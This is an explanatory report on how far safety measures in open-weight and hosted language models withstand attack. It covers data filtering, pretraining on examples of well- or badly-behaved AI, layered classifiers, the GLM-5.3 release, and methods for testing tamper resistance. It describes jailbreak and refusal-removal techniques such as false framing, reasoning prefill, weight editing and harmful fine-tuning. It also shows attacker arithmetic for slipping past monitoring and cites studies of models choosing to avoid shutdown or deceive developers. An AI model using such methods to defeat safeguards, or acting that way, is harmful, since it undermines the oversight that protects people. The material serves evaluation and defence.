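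They also tried teaching the models falsehoods by having another model rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong information and mixing the altered versions into the last stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the scores on dangerous biology. They suspect that the false papers still made the models more familiar with the vocabulary, and that errors invented separately for each paper did not produce a coherent false belief.

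The larger gap is harmful behaviour that needs no rare knowledge. For example, any model that can write a polite letter can also write a threatening one. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of pretraining and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models of this kind with fine-tuning, the filtered models did not consistently resist better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but fails for tendencies, which a model can learn from almost any text. Some exposure to bad behaviour may help a model recognise and refuse it.

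A model seems able to learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had read text with the medical words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the successful model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

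### Trying to make gpt-oss more dangerous

An attacker who wants more than compliance has to add ability that the model doesn't have. OpenAI tried this on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expert staff, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's own training methods.

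The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability held up. Its biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it browsed the web better and had gained new skill. It still scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and led by one point on the fourth. It was generally the best open-weight model, but only by small margins over DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The extra training made almost no difference in hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools, which more hacking practice did not fix.

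This fits the idea that giving a model new abilities costs much more than making it comply. But gpt-oss had already been trained extensively, so more training with the same methods may have had little to add. Wallace and colleagues also note that a real attacker might do better, for example by using more varied data, better tools, or further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

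OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. To test whether this had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability without this reduction, after training both not to refuse. The two did about equally well on biology. Because about half of the text remained, this is not evidence against stricter filters. It does suggest that readers learn little from a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data unless the developer also reports how much is left.

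OpenAI was evaluating its own model here, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the adversarially trained model fell short of "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, were slightly less reassuring, with the model about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. However, OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same adversarial training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

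The comparison is also out of date, because all these models are from 2025 and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. The finding that gpt-oss added little was relative to what was already available that summer, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still add up to a dangerous level.

### Good examples in pretraining

Before safety training begins, developers can try to change how a model is inclined to behave, as well as using filtering to limit what it knows. Elasticity theory and the symmetry objection both imply that this should make safety behaviour last longer.

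In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, one of which was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They generated millions of articles, stories and textbook chapters about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with one set showing the AI behaving well and another showing it behaving badly. Either set made up about 1% of the pretraining text of a model trained on it. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers.

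| Pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The result on new scenarios matters most because the researchers wrote documents to match the first set of scenarios, so a model could have learned those answers more or less directly.

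All the models then went through the same later training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. Afterwards, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%, so the advantage survived. The good examples lowered scores on seven ability tests by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points, with larger drops on some.

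Two results show that what a model learns first doesn't always determine how it behaves later. The model that had read about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary model after the later training, perhaps because it had a clearer idea of what to avoid. Good examples also helped when they came late. Tice and colleagues took a finished base model and trained it on 1 billion more tokens, half of them good examples. After the later training it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen ten times as many good examples throughout pretraining. Based on their figure of 20,000 GPU-hours for a full run, the extra billion tokens would take about 36 GPU-hours, or some $70 at $2 an hour, not counting the cost of writing the documents. A billion tokens is far too little to outweigh 550 billion by volume, so the amount of data can't fully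 explain which behavior lasts.

Timing may matter in other ways. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, with ordinary text generation, models stayed safest after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics if safety material was introduced about 20% of the way through pretraining. The best time was different when a safety-guided search chose the answers.

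We still don't know how much any of this would slow an attacker. Tice and colleagues tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting well with real tools. The later training they used was meant to make the models safer or more helpful, so it was a weak test of whether the effect of the good examples would last. The good behaviour did last through some harmless fine-tuning. But the good examples gave no protection against the kind of narrow harmful training that makes a model misbehave broadly, as training on insecure code did to GPT-4o. This was the closest the study came to testing an attack.

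## Layered safeguards in deployed systems

Refusal training, hardening and data filtering all work through the model's weights. A company that hosts its model can also put safeguards around it, so that an attack has to get past several of them. Engineers call this defence in depth. No safeguard has to be perfect, because another may catch what it misses. The protection this gives depends on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks and which of them an attacker can switch off.

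### Which layers an attacker can reach

A host can check who its customers are before they send anything, and can reserve its most capable models for organisations it has vetted. A filter, typically a smaller language model, then reads each request. The main model may refuse, and if it answers, another filter can read the answer. The host can also monitor for suspicious patterns across many requests and close the accounts responsible. If the developer filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data, the model's lack of that knowledge is another safeguard.

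| Layer | Customer who sends requests | Customer who fine-tunes through the host | Anyone with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Has to pass them | Has to pass them | Faces none |
| Filters on requests and answers | Has to get past them | Has to get past them | Can leave them out |
| Trained refusals | Has to get past them | Can weaken them | Can remove them |
| Monitoring and account closure | Risks losing access | Risks losing access | Faces neither |
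| Missing knowledge | Can supply it in a request | Can also supply it in training data | Can supply it either way |

Qi and colleagues broke a model's refusals through a fine-tuning service for 20 cents. An attacker who does this still has to run the model on the host's computers, where the host can filter its answers and monitor how people use it. Attackers who download the weights avoid these safeguards and face only the two layers inside the model, which they can work on in private.

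### How the layers combine

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they miss attacks independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, the second and third add nothing and 10% get through.

Real layers fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap, and even a small overlap lets many more attacks through. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, including 2% that exploit a weakness all three share, perhaps because the developer built them from similar models and data. If the layers miss the remaining attacks independently, about 2.05% of all attacks get through, twenty times as many as with full independence. A fourth layer with the same weakness lowers this only to 2.00%, so a developer would do better to look for the shared weakness than to add more layers.

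Attackers can also try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each try has a 0.1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes a thousand independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries aren't independent, since repeating the same request mostly produces the same failure, while a person who learns from failures improves. Still, a system that blocks 99.9% of attacks may soon be broken if trying is free.

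Detection puts a price on trying. Let d be the chance that a failed try gets the attacker's account closed. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

q / (q + (1 − q) × d)

With q still at 0.1%, an attacker succeeds on about 9% of accounts if d is 1%, and on about 1% if d is 10%. The attacker therefore needs 11 accounts on average in the first case and 101 in the second. If each new account that passes the identity checks costs $50 (an invented price), the attacker pays about $550 in the first case and $5,000 in the second. The filters are equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the host notices a failure.

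Publishing the weights changes every term. Each external layer then misses 100% of attacks, so if trained refusals miss 10%, 10% of attacks get through. The attacker can also tamper with the model until the refusals miss nearly every attack. Because nobody is monitoring the attacker's use of the model, d falls to zero.

### Filters on hosted models

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives detailed figures for a system of this kind. The system uses two filters meant to stop people getting help with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wrote rules about what is and isn't allowed, had a language model generate examples from the rules, and trained the filters on those examples. One filter reads requests, and the other reads each answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

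In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, the filters raised the share blocked from 14% to more than 95%. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests, and the refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the version that best resisted human attackers was not the one with the low refusal rate. Anthropic put the more practical version online in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. The 339 people who tried spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got answers to all eight test questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

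Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It checks each answer together with the request that led to it, because some attacks look harmless when a filter checks the request or the answer alone. A first stage that needs little compute screens everything, partly by examining the main model's internal activations, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more thorough second stage.

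| | First system (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human attack | Over 3,000 on the prototype, about 3,700 in public | Over 1,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None on the prototype, one in public | None |
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |

The miss rates of the successor's two stages don't multiply like those of the three layers in the earlier example. The second stage checks only what the first flags, so an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it checks, 11.8% get through, slightly more than the 10% that would get through with the second stage alone. The first stage is there to save computing. It has to err heavily towards flagging, which is acceptable because a false alarm only leads to a check by the second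 stage.

Fewer false alarms also make monitoring more useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 39% chance of setting off at least one alarm, so a host can't sensibly close accounts after a single alarm. The chance of five or more is only about 1 in 6,000 if false alarms are independent, whereas an attacker whose every failure raises an alarm reaches five after five failed tries. In practice, alarm counts separate attackers from harmless customers less cleanly, because a microbiologist will set off far more alarms than a novelist and a patient attacker can spread tries over many accounts.

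The hours in the table are a poor guide to the minimum an attacker needs, because they add up all participants' work, including that of people who made no progress. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, whose specialists test safeguards in cooperation with developers, gives a better idea. It compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than 7 hours in the second. They had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

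At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, those times are worth about $25 and $1,000. The second sum is only about twice the roughly $500 that one tester reportedly spent on computing to remove the refusals from Kimi K2.5, so breaking a well-defended hosted model does not cost dramatically more than breaking a large open-weight one. However, few people have the skill to break the hosted model in 7 hours, and a host that notices the attack can fix the vulnerability, whereas modified weights keep working.

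### Fine-tuning through the host

A host that sells fine-tuning gives up part of its advantage. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, consider an attacker who mixes some harmful examples into an ordinary dataset. The resulting model still does the ordinary task well, so a host that checks only task performance won't notice the problem.

Screening the uploaded data helps only partly. A filter can miss disguised examples, and privacy rules or contracts may stop the host from inspecting everything. Some data can also weaken refusals without containing anything harmful, as Qi and colleagues showed with the Alpaca and Dolly datasets.

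Akram and colleagues propose combining Vaccine and Booster to harden the model before any customer has access to it. Each training step takes about four times the compute of ordinary safety training, but the host only has to do this training once. Their test is too small to show whether the method works, because it used ten prompts and a single run per configuration. The best refusal rate after an attack was 50%, or five refusals. That result came from a variant that used only Booster's part, and the combined method scored lower.

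A host can also test each fine-tuned model on a standard set of harmful requests before giving the customer access, and keep filtering the model's answers afterward. The filters work equally well whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests.

### GLM-5.3 before and after release

A company has less control over a model's safeguards once it releases the model publicly instead of running it only on its own servers. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that the weights would be held back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on practice hacking tasks. During the delay, only selected security partners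 could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. The company conceded that it could not control what people did to the model after release.

Z.ai then published the weights, after which the access controls no longer mattered. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model's licence explicitly allows users to fine-tune it and produce modified versions, with an added condition for businesses that sell access to it.

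Whether this matters depends on what the model can do without its refusals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, had already assessed the previous version. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2, and described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as mixed. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), the assessment called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the best US models. Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September.

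| Tester and test | GLM-5.3 | US model compared |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| CAISI, ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic, taking control of open-source programs | 4% | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

CAISI's figures show a wide gap, while Anthropic's show a difference of only six attempts in 410, which could easily be chance. The results differ partly because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced five months earlier, while CAISI used the best US score. Scoring also matters, as Vonk notes that CAISI takes the best of three attempts and gives partial credit, while Anthropic counts complete exploits per attempt. A success rate of 12% per attempt becomes 32% over three independent attempts.

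Other testers place open-weight models in roughly the same position. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and finds that recent open-weight models match closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

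### What the comparison with Claude measures

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models.

Vonk breaks that range down by technique, with 50 tries of each. Giving the model a false account of the situation worked 64% of the time. A technique that requires control over how the model begins its reasoning worked 92% of the time, and editing the weights worked every time. The edited model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%. It did no worse on science questions, so it would meet the capability constraint, at least on that measure.

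According to Vonk, Anthropic could try only the first technique on Claude through its public interface, and Claude refused. The interface doesn't allow the second, and the third needs weights that Anthropic doesn't publish. Claude was protected from these two because customers don't have the access those techniques require, so the result isn't evidence that its trained refusals are sturdier than GLM-5.3's. The removal experiments on other models give strong reason to expect that the same kind of edit would work on Claude if someone stole its weights.

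Even the first result doesn't rule out occasional successes. If Anthropic tried the false account 50 times on Claude too, with no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor. Vonk points out that Anthropic's analysis ends by asking governments to test the model's successors, and that it describes the release as lacking "meaningful safeguards" without mentioning the two-week delay. The conflict of interest is a reason to read the framing carefully, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. CAISI, which has no model to sell, also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open-weight model. Anthropic's tests are the main evidence that GLM-5.3's refusals are easy to bypass, though they agree with what independent researchers have found on many smaller models.

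The two companies' delays gave defenders time they could use, unlike the delays that hardening produces. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, and Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once someone has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, attackers can no longer exploit it, even with a capable model. Z.ai's two weeks with its security partners served the same purpose, but that is very little time to find and fix flaws in the world's software.

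### The case for releasing weights anyway

A filter that blocks an attacker's request will often block a defender's too, because the two may ask for the same thing. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, turned to GLM-5.2 for defensive work when US models refused to help. A needless refusal during an attack does far more harm than the average refusal, but a refusal rate measured across all traffic counts them equally. Registration schemes for vetted organisations are meant to solve this, but the company that sells the model still decides who counts as a defender.

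Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems. Vonk describes a session in which the model worked for a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, and found several unknown flaws in a popular browser. Anthropic reported them to the browser's maintainers. The benefit depends on who finds the flaws first, because a criminal with the same model would have kept them secret.

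Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that open weights let many more people do research and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. They point to the release of DeepSeek R1, which allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Much of the evidence on removal costs exists only because researchers could download the models. Vonk, who often argues for running models at home, adds that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it, but this also means that nobody can fix it remotely.

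A fatalistic commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should focus on tightening cybersecurity instead. The shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models gives this some support. But a gap of several months is still valuable if defenders use the time, and better cybersecurity doesn't help against misuse in biology, where nobody can issue a patch. The argument is much stronger for hacking than for other dangers.

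Developers who want to publish a model with less hacking ability have few good options. A model that can find a flaw in order to fix it can also do much of an attacker's work. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether data filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security.

### Modified models in circulation

Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, according to Vonk. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

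Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face are one of the few external safeguards left after a model is released. Hugging Face can't stop anyone from modifying a model, but it decides what it distributes. Its policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether that covers a model that merely no longer refuses harmful requests. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had openly marketed for offensive hacking. In November the same creator was still offering another modified version, claiming it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one version and left others.

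Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone copies with the safeguards already removed is a different matter. Taking those copies down would force people to redo the removal unless they could find another copy. This would deter the least skilled and least patient, who may well be most of the people tempted to misuse a model.

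People who make and study these models disagree about whether they belong on the platform. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the article, Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, and Woodward agrees that security professionals can use such models for defence. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how to remove refusals by editing weights, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He would like a middle way that allows customisation without removing every safeguard.

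### Counting models and counting harm

None of these numbers measures harm. Creators tag their own uploads, and the 6,500 may include many near-copies and many models too small to be dangerous. Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. On 2 September, noze recorded 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of a smaller version, Flash. Automated systems may have made many of these downloads, and one person can download a model several times. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, so some people who downloaded it may never have run it.

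By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, takes this from the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, victims often discover intrusions late, and investigators who find malicious code usually can't tell which model wrote it. Outsiders also can't see what people ask a model on a private machine, whereas a hosted model leaves records of requests. We would therefore expect few attributed attacks early on even if criminals were using the model regularly.

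An attack attributed to a model wouldn't settle the matter either, because the attacker might have succeeded with an older model or without one. A fair assessment would also have to count the flaws that defenders found and fixed using the same weights.

The record of harm is clearer for image models. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. This material is itself the harm, so investigators can find it and often work out how someone made it. In hacking or biology, a model's output is only one step towards harm, and most of the other steps leave no trace of the model.

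## How to test whether a safeguard survives modification

A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, and investigators can seldom trace harm back to the model, so the developer has to test before release how well its safeguards withstand tampering. Most risk evaluations instead search for prompts that produce harmful answers. As Che and colleagues point out, the worst answer found this way is only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave.

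### What prompt tests miss

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress dangerous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each method at different points in training. They also included the public release of TAR, for a total of 65 models. They applied their five prompting and six tampering attacks to each model and measured how much knowledge came back.

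The original model answered 70% of the dangerous biology questions correctly. The best version trained with circuit breaking answered 26%, about what guessing would give, and the best prompting attack raised this only to 28%. The best tampering attack brought the score back to 66%, so a tester who tried only prompting would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. The fine-tuning attacks in the study used at most 16 updates and 128 examples, and a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

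The study also tested whether tampering can predict how a model will fare against prompts that nobody has thought of yet. This matters for hosted models, whose customers can't change the weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompting attack. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 against a private attack known only to members of the UK AI Security Institute. Milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to succeed on the same models as prompting attacks did. Che and colleagues then used the results of four attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompting. Including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83, which increased the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

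Fine-tuning therefore gives a conservative but imprecise estimate of a hosted model's weaknesses. For the circuit-breaking model, it would have predicted 66%, while the known prompts reached 28%. Nearly every model fails under fine-tuning, so the test also barely distinguishes a well-protected hosted model from a poorly protected one. The evidence is narrower than a count of 65 models suggests, because they all derive from one Llama model and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. In a parallel experiment with nine models trained to refuse or comply, fine-tuning again tended to do more damage than prompting, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation.

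An attacker can tamper with an open-weight model directly, so there is no need to predict whether a safeguard will survive modification. However, it is difficult to design a test that gives a meaningful result.

### Before the first attack

A tamper test starts with a description of the attacker. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four kinds: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one machine and published fine-tuning methods, professional teams that can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors whose money, data and expertise rival a developer's. Publishing the weights exposes a model to all four. Stronger attackers can share models whose safeguards they have removed, so a test that simulates a hobbyist with one GPU underestimates the tampering in the models hobbyists will end up running.

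The description should also specify what the attacker can change. Tse and colleagues list fine-tuning, editing the weights directly, manipulating activations, merging with other models and several other methods. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tried many of these against hardened models. Without such a list, a developer can test only one kind of attack and still call the model tamper-resistant in general.

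Even for a single kind of attack, the number of updates needed can be a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. When Rosati and colleagues attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models, the model trained on unfiltered data typically needed 125 updates to answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions correctly, and the one trained on filtered data needed 150. Rescaling some of the unfiltered model's weights raised the number it needed to 225. A tester who only counted updates would have ranked this model, which had no safeguard, above the one with filtered training data. The test should therefore let the attacker prepare the weights before training, and include that preparation when measuring the attacker's effort.

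Next, the tester sets the harmfulness score at which the safeguard counts as broken and the loss of model ability that disqualifies an attack. Someone who chooses these thresholds after seeing the results can make almost any safeguard pass or fail. Russinovich registered his rules before taking the measurements they applied to and dated any later amendments, so readers can check what changed and when.

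The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, increases in their harmfulness score after tampering had correlations of between 0.54 and 0.71 with increases in three other safety scores. A model near the threshold could easily pass one test and fail another. The ability limit has a similar problem. Hossain and colleagues measured ability with 560 questions, and for a model that gets 45% right, a 10% limit allows a drop of 4.5 percentage points. Chance can move the score by about 4 points in either direction. Asking the same questions before and after tampering reduces this noise, but enforcing a tight limit still requires a longer test.

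### Running the attacks

Testers should also run each attack on a copy of the model without the safeguard. If the attack fails there too, it may simply be weak, and its failure on the safeguarded model isn't evidence that the safeguard works. Before training any defence, Russinovich checked that attacking the undefended model produced answers accurate enough to be harmful.

The defended and undefended copies should get the same budget, the same data and the same amount of searching for good settings. The tester should run a separate search for each copy, because settings tuned on the undefended model may suit the defended one badly, and that mismatch would look like resistance. Hossain and colleagues tuned defences against one fixed attack, then searched again for the best attack on each finished defence.

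Testers should run each attack with several random seeds, because changing only the seed turned failed attacks on RepNoise and TAR into successful ones. A tester who runs each attack once may mistake an unlucky seed for resistance. Testers should also vary the training data and include harmless text and text on related subjects, since both have revived behaviour that a defence was supposed to have removed. They should try several fine-tuning attacks as well, because only one of the nine that Che and colleagues tested raised TAR's score on dangerous biology by more than 10 points.

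To check whether an attack ran for enough steps, Zloczower and colleagues use a test that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019 for attacks on other kinds of model. The tester doubles the number of steps, and if the attack does better, the original number was too small to support a conclusion. Carlini and colleagues also observed that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Trying every combination would take too many runs. Testing 40 settings with five seeds each takes 200 runs for one kind of attack on one model. Trying each setting with one seed, then repeating the best five with five seeds, takes 65 runs, although it may discard a good setting after one unlucky run. Testers may also be able to drop some attacks. Che and colleagues found that three factors explained 89% of the variation in success across their eleven attacks, which suggests that a few well-chosen attacks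 would reveal most of what all eleven do. Fine-tuning on harmful material behaved least like the others, so it should stay in the set.

A developer's own team may conclude that a safeguard has no weaknesses when the team has fixed only the ones it knew about. Independent testers need the weights, the undefended copy and the freedom to choose their own attacks. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, hope that a standard set of attacks will spur better safeguards for language models, as one did for image recognition. A standard set makes results comparable, but developers can train against it, so independent testers should add attacks that the developer hasn't seen.

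### Reporting the result

If testers measure a model only before and after an attack, they can't tell when the safeguard failed. *TamperTest* gives the example of one model that stays safe for 400 steps and another that fails at step 50. If both end in the same state, a before-and-after test rates them as equal. The framework instead measures safety and ability every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, multiplies the two at each point, and takes the area under the resulting curve:

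tamper resistance = ∫ safety(t) × ability(t) dt

TAR came last of the eleven models tested. Over the whole attack it scored 0.92 for safety but only 0.14 for ability.

A single number makes models easy to rank, but a model designed to self-destruct would score poorly, even though that defence is meant to leave the attacker with a useless model. A single number also combines ability lost during hardening, which hurts the developer's customers, with ability lost during the attack, which hurts the attacker. Plotting harmfulness and ability separately against cost avoids both problems. If there were several attacks, the report should give the worst result and the average. The worst result is relevant to removal cost, while Hossain and colleagues treat the average as a sign of how much an attacker would need to search.

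Readers should be able to convert the cost axis into money, so it should include the search for settings, any preparation of the weights, and the cost of obtaining data, as well as the training itself. The report should also state the largest budget tested, for example "We found no successful attack up to 10,000 steps, or about $50", so that other people can check and use the claim. Readers told only that a model resists tampering may assume that it would resist an attack with any budget.

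### A worked cost curve

The figures in this example are invented. A developer attacks a defended model and an undefended copy under the same conditions. Before the attacks, the developer sets the harmfulness threshold at 0.5 and the permitted loss of ability at 10% of each model's score at release.

| Training steps | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, ability | Defended, harmfulness | Defended, ability |
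|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The attack has broken the undefended model by 100 steps. The defended model passes the harmfulness threshold by 1,000 steps, but its ability has fallen to 0.50 and the limit is 0.513, so the attack doesn't count. By 10,000 steps its ability has partly recovered and the attack succeeds. The hardening gain is

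G = 10,000 / 100 = 100

The verdict depends on when the developer stops testing and how much lost ability it allows.

| Testing stops at | 10% loss allowed | 20% loss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | Safeguard holds | Safeguard holds |
| 1,000 steps | Safeguard holds | Broken, gain of 10 |
| 10,000 steps | Broken, gain of 100 | Broken, gain of 10 |

With the 10% limit, a developer who stopped testing at 1,000 steps could truthfully report that every attack had failed. With the 20% limit, the gain falls to 10, because the attacker can stop at 1,000 steps and accept the weaker model. If the developer instead measured the 10% from the undefended model's score of 0.60, an attack would count only if it left the model with a score of at least 0.54, and no attack on the defended model would qualify. But that rule would credit the safeguard for ability the model lost when the developer hardened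 it.

The gain of 100 is also imprecise. The undefended model might already have been broken after 10 steps, in which case the gain could be as high as 1,000. The defended model might have met both conditions between 100 and 1,000 steps, after its harmfulness passed 0.5 and before its ability fell below 0.513, which would put the gain below 10. Only more closely spaced measurements could settle this. Repeated runs could also lower the gain. If one 1,000-step run in five kept enough ability, an attacker would need 5,000 steps on average, for a gain of 50.

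Suppose that 10,000 steps cost $50, in line with the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues give for thousands of steps. Breaking the undefended model would then cost 50 cents and breaking the defended one $50, so the hundredfold gain adds $49.50 to the attacker's costs.

### From the test to the release decision

If an attack that likely attackers could carry out succeeds, as it does in the example, the developer should plan as though the refusals did not exist and must justify release on other grounds.

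A release decision could rest on what the model can do without its safeguards. The developer removes them, trains the model to be as dangerous as a well-resourced attacker could make it, and measures the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues recommend full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants" as well as for the original. This rule doesn't count refusals as protection, which is reasonable when removing them costs $50. They also recommend comparing the model with what people can already get elsewhere, since a release that only duplicates cheap and accessible abilities adds little risk.

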